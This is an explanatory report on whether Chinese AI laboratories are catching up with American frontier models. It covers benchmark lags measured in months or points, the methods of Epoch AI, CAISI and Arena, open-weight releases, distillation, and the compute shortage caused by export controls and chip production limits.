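# The US–China AI race: whether Chinese catch-up in frontier AI changes the balance of power

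## What it would mean for China to catch up

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies have led, with Chinese companies behind them. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put the gap at "several months or more" in April 2026. By July a Chinese model was within three points of the leader on one prominent ranking, but by November the Americans had pulled ahead again. Both governments treat the gap as a matter of national power, but people mean different things by "catching up", and how much the gap matters depends on which meaning they have in mind.

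### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model that led the field in January may be ordinary by December, so a Chinese laboratory that matches last winter's best American model has not caught up. Companies also apply the term to their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model for your hardest projects", but only comparison with rival models can show whether that label is accurate.

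Most frontier models are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, developers start with random weights, have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. They then train it further on tasks such as programming problems, strengthening whatever led to answers that worked. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post for last summer's leading Chinese model, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Fortune (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 at 1.6 trillion. More parameters generally allow more complex reasoning, though the quality of the training also matters.

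Using a trained model is called inference. The model's weights stay fixed while a computer runs each request through them. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time a customer makes a request. Inference costs more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task such as writing a program with little human direction.

AI companies need computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and serve users. Compute comes from specialised chips, the best known of which are made by the American company Nvidia. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Many of these chips can be used either for training or for serving users, so a laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its current one. Chinese laboratories have less compute than their American competitors,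 partly because of US export controls on advanced chips and partly, as Chan told the committee, because they have less capital.

Companies also differ in what they release. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that the weights (the model's trained parameters) stay on the developer's computers and customers pay to send requests to them. Many Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. A developer can cut off a customer's access to a closed model but cannot recall weights that have been downloaded. Running an open-weight model can still be expensive. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 AI chips, which most individuals cannot afford. Developers can also release weights without the training data or the full training recipe, so someone who can run a model may be unable to build a similar one.

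### The laboratories

A "laboratory" in this field usually means a company, or a division of one, that trains its own models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

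The Chinese field is more crowded, and its companies have odder origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes Kimi, and MiniMax is another specialist with its own model family. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has had particular success with Seedance, a video generator. Gul argues that China can be a serious competitor without any one of these companies beating OpenAI or Anthropic on every measure. If one or two fail, others remain, and different companies can lead in different kinds of model. That seems right about resilience, but having so many companies may also be a drawback, since they must divide a limited supply of chips.

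### From the 2017 plan to the American lead of November 2026

Five dates mark the course of the competition.

- In 2017 the Chinese government adopted its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, whose targets, as the bank report JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives them, were to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.
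- In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them, and it issued further controls a year later.
- On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model whose performance and cheap training surprised many Americans and which, as Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, recalls, some industry watchers called a "Sputnik moment".
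- On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), ranked third in the world with a score of 57, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- In November 2026 new American models restored a clear lead: Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with models from Google and Anthropic next in line.

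The size of that last change is hard to judge. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), found no Chinese model in the top ten in early December. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for the leader. But Artificial Analysis (2026) had rebuilt its index between the July and November rankings, with harder tasks and more private questions, so July's three-point gap and December's eighteen-point gap aren't directly comparable. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version, and thinks the new tests may have exposed a difference that the old ones missed.

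### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that China has caught up can mean that Chinese models do as well as American ones on tests, that Chinese laboratories can build such models unaided, or that having them makes China more powerful relative to other states. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another, though it is easy to go straight from test scores to conclusions about power.

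The claim about scores is the easiest to check, and its best support came in July 2026 with the launch of Moonshot's K3. But Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance and that users would find a "noticeable gap". Within hours of the launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early scores and demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model did everyday work. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared training on the answers of stronger models to teaching pupils for the exam, which can raise marks without a matching gain in learning.

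"Unaided" is ambiguous, because help can come from chips, model outputs or published research. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware, and that within weeks of its release in June 2026 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can make a popular model without Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence that it can make a frontier model, since customers choose models for price as well as ability.

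*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It finds that Chinese entities are using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic ones, a practice engineers call distillation. Chan considers distillation a serious problem and wants it stopped, but told Congress that it improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese laboratories have achieved.

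Independence matters because a country that reached parity by relying on a rival's products could use the models it had, but could not be sure of keeping up with the next ones. 祁 observes that American companies are now trying to reduce this spread of capability, which would force their pursuers to rely more on their own models, compute, data and training methods. Parity that depends on access to a rival's products ends when the access does, unless the follower no longer needs it by then.

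The claim about power is even less closely tied to the other two. China could gain power without reaching parity if cheap, slightly weaker models spread widely through its factories and government offices. It could also reach parity and gain little power if its firms and armed forces were slow to use what its laboratories built, or if other states benefited just as much.

### How a model could become power

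The balance of power is the distribution among states of the means to coerce, resist and influence one another. It is relative, so if AI made the Chinese and American economies equally more productive, both countries would be richer, but the balance between them might hardly change. Both could still gain power relative to other countries.

Leverage is the narrower ability to change another state's behaviour by giving or withholding something it needs. China already dominates the supply of critical minerals, for example, and JPMorganChase reports that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate against Beijing while the United States depends on Chinese inputs. An AI model would give a country this kind of leverage only if another state needed the model, had no good substitute and feared losing it.

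The two governments appear to be betting on different accounts of how AI turns into power. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting that frontier capability brings a strategic advantage rivals cannot overcome, and China as betting on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems. Chan makes a similar distinction and says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. A lag of several months could be the most important number in the competition on the American view, but a minor one on the Chinese view. There are at least four routes from a model to power, and which bet is right could differ among them.

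A short lead in AI could affect military and cyber power sooner than other kinds of power. JPMorganChase points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found software flaws human experts and earlier AI systems had missed, and argues that this ability could widen the differences between states "overnight". A state with such a model can fix flaws in its own systems and search for them in a rival's before the rival can do the same. The bank also expects China to develop comparable technology, so the advantage would be temporary. Conventional forces adopt AI more slowly because they have to buy and test new systems and train people to use them, and a lead of a few months may disappear in that time.

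Economic strength depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a country's firms, public services and armed forces. The quality of the best model may matter less than the number of organisations that use a good one. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 to 2% is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His figures are rhetorical estimates, but the reasoning fits China's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. The payoff is uncertain for both countries. As of May 2026, JPMorganChase found that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared across the economy.

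China could gain more influence than the United States over third countries even if its models remain behind. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that teams from Japan to Africa are building on them. A government or company that wants a cheap, adaptable model under its own control has reason to choose an open-weight one even when a better closed model exists. But downloads alone would give Beijing little leverage, because it could not take back the weights from a country that ran a Chinese model on its own machines. It would have more if that country also relied on Chinese cloud services, chips and technical standards.

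A small lead might grow by itself through research, because laboratories use AI models to help build their successors. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If better models make research faster, the leading laboratory improves faster than the one behind and the gap widens. 祁 suspects that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, is becoming a more important factor than compute and distillation, and that it may help explain why the Americans drew away in the second half of 2026. 祁 also raises the possibility that the wider gap was an accident of release dates. If the feedback is weak, or if the supply of chips limits it, Chinese laboratories could stay about the same distance behind for years.

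## How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models from just over one month to eight months behind, and some analysts gave the gap as a percentage instead. The estimates differ partly because evaluators use different tests and partly because they convert test scores into months in different ways.

### From scores to months

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

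Kimi K2.6 shows how the rule works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. The best American models had stayed at about 150 from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. American models therefore passed K2.6's score five months before its release. The measured lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then falls, so China looks closest on the day of a launch.

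The estimated gap also depends on the starting date. Suppose a Chinese company had released an exact equal of GPT-5 in April 2026. It would have been eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but only five by Epoch's rule, because no American company released anything clearly better than GPT-5 until November 2025.

Another approach is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the two lines. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) because progress comes in jumps and models' scores rarely match, but concedes that a smooth line can hide a real change of pace.

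Epoch's newer figures suggest that the gap has narrowed since 2025. From January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares the two countries only indirectly, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. In the older data no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The Chinese model K2.6 has since passed it by about four points.

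### The US government's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, borrows its method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the probability *p* of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the chance approaches certainty as θ rises above δ. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' results on each task. Because the calculation accounts for difficulty, models that took different tests can share one scale. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

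CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted the five fields equally. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had suggested V4 was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

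Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was the restricted set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The results, excluding cyber security, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Field | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
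|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
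| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on each of the first four benchmarks, but V4 trailed it by at most seven points on the two public ones and by 33 or 34 on the two private ones. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on the public questions or very similar ones, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because the private tests seem to separate all models more sharply, including American ones. Claude Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by two and seven points on the public benchmarks and by 16 and 18 on the private ones.

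An earlier evaluation produced similarly uneven results. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model got 93% on a mathematics benchmark, slightly more than GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified it got 56%, while Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, got 67%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the lag was six months, down from eight. This is weak evidence of a trend by itself, because the two figures are based on models from different companies and slightly different sets of tests, but Epoch's figures also suggest that the lag is shrinking.

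### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be true

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a very different impression. It reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. CAISI published its eight-month estimate for V4 two months later.

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top American model had 1,503 points in March and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39. In a rating system of this kind, the probability that a voter prefers the higher-rated model depends only on the difference *d*:

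P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 39-point difference means users preferred the American model about 56% of the time, a real but modest advantage.

The 2.7% figure is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464. It has no useful meaning because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, like that of Celsius. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the same 39 points would become 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would make them 8.4%.

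CAISI's scale also has an arbitrary zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, though the margins of error on the two scores mean the figure could be from about 11 to 18. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. But on an easy task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do only four or five percentage points better. The mathematics benchmarks in the table, where every model scores above 90%, could therefore hardly have shown a large gap even if there was one.

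The two findings are compatible because Arena's voters chose between answers to their own requests, many of which both models could probably handle well, while CAISI measured success on tasks that many models fail. A company choosing a chatbot for routine questions might reasonably care more about the 56%, but one that wants an agent to finish a long programming job has more reason to care about the 93%.

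Arena's later ratings differ little among the strongest models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("Weekly ranking of large AI models") lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena for 16 to 22 November, with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, with 1,488. The gap was 39 points again, although both countries had released several generations of models since March. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, was seventh on Arena with 1,503, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Those ratings imply that users would prefer Fable 5.2 to K3 only 52% of the time. IT之家 cautions that the rankings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute measure of ability.

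Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, produced another widely quoted series of percentages. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap on leading benchmarks at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives a figure of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the percentages, so it's hard to know what a 3% gap would mean for someone using the models. Less than three weeks after China Daily's article, an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for the leading American model.

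### Kimi K3 and the case for parity

The case that China had caught up was strongest in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came third on Artificial Analysis's index. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat both on Arena in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited Arena's rankings and said that America's commanding lead "is gone".

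K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 compared K3 with the American models just above and just below it and got a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same calculation on Epoch's scale gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Using trend lines instead gave 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. K3 had no official Epoch score at the time, so scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from the results then available, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

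scaling01 trusts the longer estimates more. Artificial Analysis chose the weights of its tests by hand, and 58% of the weight went to agents and short programming tasks, which are among K3's strengths. Epoch's method estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates models of similar ability. Moonshot's own selection was also narrow. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested long documents or really difficult mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, which does set very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old.

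In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He pointed out that K3's preliminary Epoch score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a very good model, but it was about as good as their steady rate of improvement would have predicted for July 2026, so the score was not evidence that Chinese progress had sped up. Mowshowitz also thought that a shorter lag might not mean a smaller difference in ability, because "the months are denser now". If American models improve faster, a follower four months behind can be missing as much as one eight months behind used to be.

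Mowshowitz collected other estimates, some longer and some shorter than his own. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put K3 about eight months behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but noted that it had other advantages. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, found it about equal in programming to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. Chinese experts have tended to give shorter figures. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thought the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed to two to three months.

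UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government assessment, covered only cyber security, so it does not settle how far behind Chinese models are overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in that field.

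The broadest evidence from July fits a lag of four to six months better than parity. The size of the gap also depends on which American company is used for comparison. Based on a preliminary Epoch score for K3, a Chinese model, thezvi placed it behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now houses Musk's AI work.

### The wider gap after October

When Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a new version on 27 October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from three points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Most of the increase came from the new tests, since changing the index did not make any model worse.

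Private questions or answers now carried 60% of the weight, up from 45%, and the tasks were harder. Either change could have widened the gap. Private questions remove any benefit from training on public ones, and harder questions reveal differences that easy ones hide, even if nobody has trained for the test. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

K3.1 Pro was furthest behind the leading models on difficult academic questions and scientific research. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out research tasks on a computer, it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two programming tests, it scored 67%, the highest of any model measured. A single figure for how far behind Chinese models are averages over these differences.

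The gap then widened again under the new tests, to 18 points by early December. MiniMax-M4, released on 3 December, became the top-ranked Chinese model, but its 47 points only matched K3.1 Pro's score and left it four points short of the top ten, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all fall out of the top ten: has the US–China AI gap widened again?").

虎嗅网, a Chinese business site, compares the 18-point gap with a four-point gap in January, when Kimi K2.5 ranked fifth in the world. That comparison is misleading because the January score comes from the old tests. The rise from 12 points to 18 is better evidence of a widening gap because both figures come from the new version. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

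Even so, six weeks is a short time, and American companies had just released several new models. Some Chinese companies were also improving quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 2 December, scored 42, ten points more than its predecessor but still well short of the leaders. The 18-point gap can't be converted into months without scores for older American models on the same tests, which would show when the best American model reached 47. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October to track ability over time on one continuous scale, which should make such comparisons easier.

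### Disputes over the tests

Outsiders cannot check a private test. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not released a full description of it when it published the V4 results. A Chinese company might also doubt that an American government agency would judge its models neutrally. These concerns are fair, but CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, supplied the other private test, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by almost the same margin on both. On FrontierCode 2.0, another closed programming benchmark, run by the private company Cognition, the best open-weight model scored 28% in October, against 46% for the leader.

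Anyone can check results on public tests, but developers can also train their models for them. Mowshowitz thinks that laboratories now do this less crudely than they used to, and that strong results across many benchmarks prove that a model is good, even if they modestly overstate how good. Developers' own summaries deserve more caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also trailed on the public SWE-Bench Verified, with 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%, so secret questions were not the only reason for the difference.

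The way a test is set up can also change a model's score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. The amount of computing a model may use on each task can matter more. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a difference larger than the December gap between the countries. Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort.

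CAISI tries to limit these effects by giving models the same budgets and agent software. It also reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores on some public benchmarks, so it is unlikely to have been running the models badly. A fixed budget could still penalise a model that needs more steps to reach the same answer. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison, because a model that needs more computing for each task is less useful to a country short of chips.

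### Models the public has not seen

Nearly all of these figures compare models that the public can use, and American laboratories have had stronger ones that the public could not. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, in June. When a Chinese model reaches that level, counting from Fable 5's release will understate the lag by up to three and a half months. The February version may have been weaker than the one announced in April, which would make the error smaller.

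This is why a lag based on public models is best read as a minimum. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but they probably hold them back for less time than American laboratories do. If the delays were equal, they would cancel out. scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add another month to the gap, and Mowshowitz describes DeepSeek as having released R1 as soon as it was viable, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was.

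All of the lags above measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Matching today's best American model could take China longer than that if Chinese models are improving more slowly. In July scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line on Epoch's scale and projected that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months.

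## Computing power and export controls

Chinese laboratories are short of compute for several reasons. The most commonly cited is that the United States stops them from buying the best chips. Chinese factories also make few advanced chips, Chinese companies spend less on data centres, and Beijing has turned away Nvidia products that Washington was willing to sell.

### From the factory to the laboratory

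An AI chip has two main components. Logic dies, small pieces of silicon packed with transistors, do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply them with data. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC.

Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, peaks at 2 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 quadrillion. On eight-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process, the Ascend is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei lags partly because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. The best mass-production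 process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next generation of chips will use.

SMIC also has to discard a larger share of the chips it makes. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited estimates that only 5% to 20% of Ascend dies were usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's.

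Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but Chinese factories can supply high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of them. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. The remaining 750,000 use a slower, more plentiful type of memory. Huawei designed these chips for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, where slow memory matters less. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year, so it will need far more Chinese memory just to maintain production.

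Chips also need good software, and Epoch AI considers the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output. But Chinese chips have started to run popular models and train new ones, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes. Meituan says its all-Chinese training run used a cluster of 50,000 chips, as reported in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

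A laboratory divides its compute among experiments, training runs and serving customers. Experiments are the easiest to cut, but cutting them may do the most harm, because they show which ideas deserve a full training run. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on their own machines, which eases the burden of serving customers but not the shortage of chips for experiments. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services have helped Chinese models spread in this way.

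### How large the shortage is

Analysts usually convert different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, but the result depends on the kind of arithmetic. On eight-bit numbers, a B300 is equivalent to a little over two H100s. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 is equivalent to about 3.4 H100s by this measure, because TPP counts the B300's fast four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

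The number format used to measure computing power can more than double the apparent American lead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the US advantage in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling, at 21 to one if Nvidia's newest chips work with eight-bit numbers and 49 to one if they work with four-bit numbers. Both ratios are based on theoretical peak speeds and leave out memory and software, where Huawei is often even weaker.

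The table gives the main estimates in B300-equivalents. The conversions from H100-equivalents are approximate.

| What the estimate counts | Made by | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | IFP | 6.89 million (all US firms) | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei) | 43–111 |
| Chips made in 2026 | Epoch AI | 6.8 million (Nvidia) | 260,000 (Huawei) | 26 |
| New compute acquired in 2026, if China smuggles 4% of US chips | IFP | 5.2 million | 440,000 | 12 |
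| Installed AI supercomputers, 2025 | IFP | – | – | 5 |
| One large site, November 2026 | Epoch AI | 500,000 (Colossus 2) | 36,000 (Horinger) | 14 |
| One laboratory, end of 2026 | Center for Technology and Statecraft | 1.8 million (OpenAI or Anthropic) | 360,000 (ByteDance Seed) or under 50,000 (DeepSeek) | 5 or over 36 |

The production ratios are larger than the ratios for new and installed compute because they leave out the foreign chips that China obtains. In IFP's smuggling scenario, China would obtain four per cent of American output, or about 276,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than the 167,000 that IFP expected all of China's chipmakers to produce. This would reduce the American advantage in new compute from 31:1 to about 12:1.

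The ratio for installed computers is smaller because it includes chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years, when they could still get more of them. The benefit of those purchases will fade quickly. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so roughly 70% of the stock at the end of a typical year is less than a year old. If the United States starts with five times China's stock, multiplies its own by 3.3 in a year and acquires 12 times as much new compute as China does, it ends the year with about eight times China's stock.

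Comparisons between individual labs also depend on how each country divides its chips among its labs. Figures from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, reported by Huxiu (虎嗅网) in December, put Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, at a fifth of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute, and DeepSeek at less than a thirty-sixth. If the centre's unit is close to IFP's, Seed alone has more than twice as much compute as IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, so ByteDance must have got much of it from older purchases, foreign chips or rented machines.

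Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, puts Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the largest American site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size. A laboratory can spread its work over several sites, though, so the size of the largest one does not limit its total compute.

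Lower spending explains some of the shortage. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made capital investments of 64.7 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion in the second quarter. The export controls may account for part of that difference too, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres.

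### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has been a major source of compute for China. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000, or some 200,000 to 300,000 B300-equivalents, is about a third of all the compute in China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

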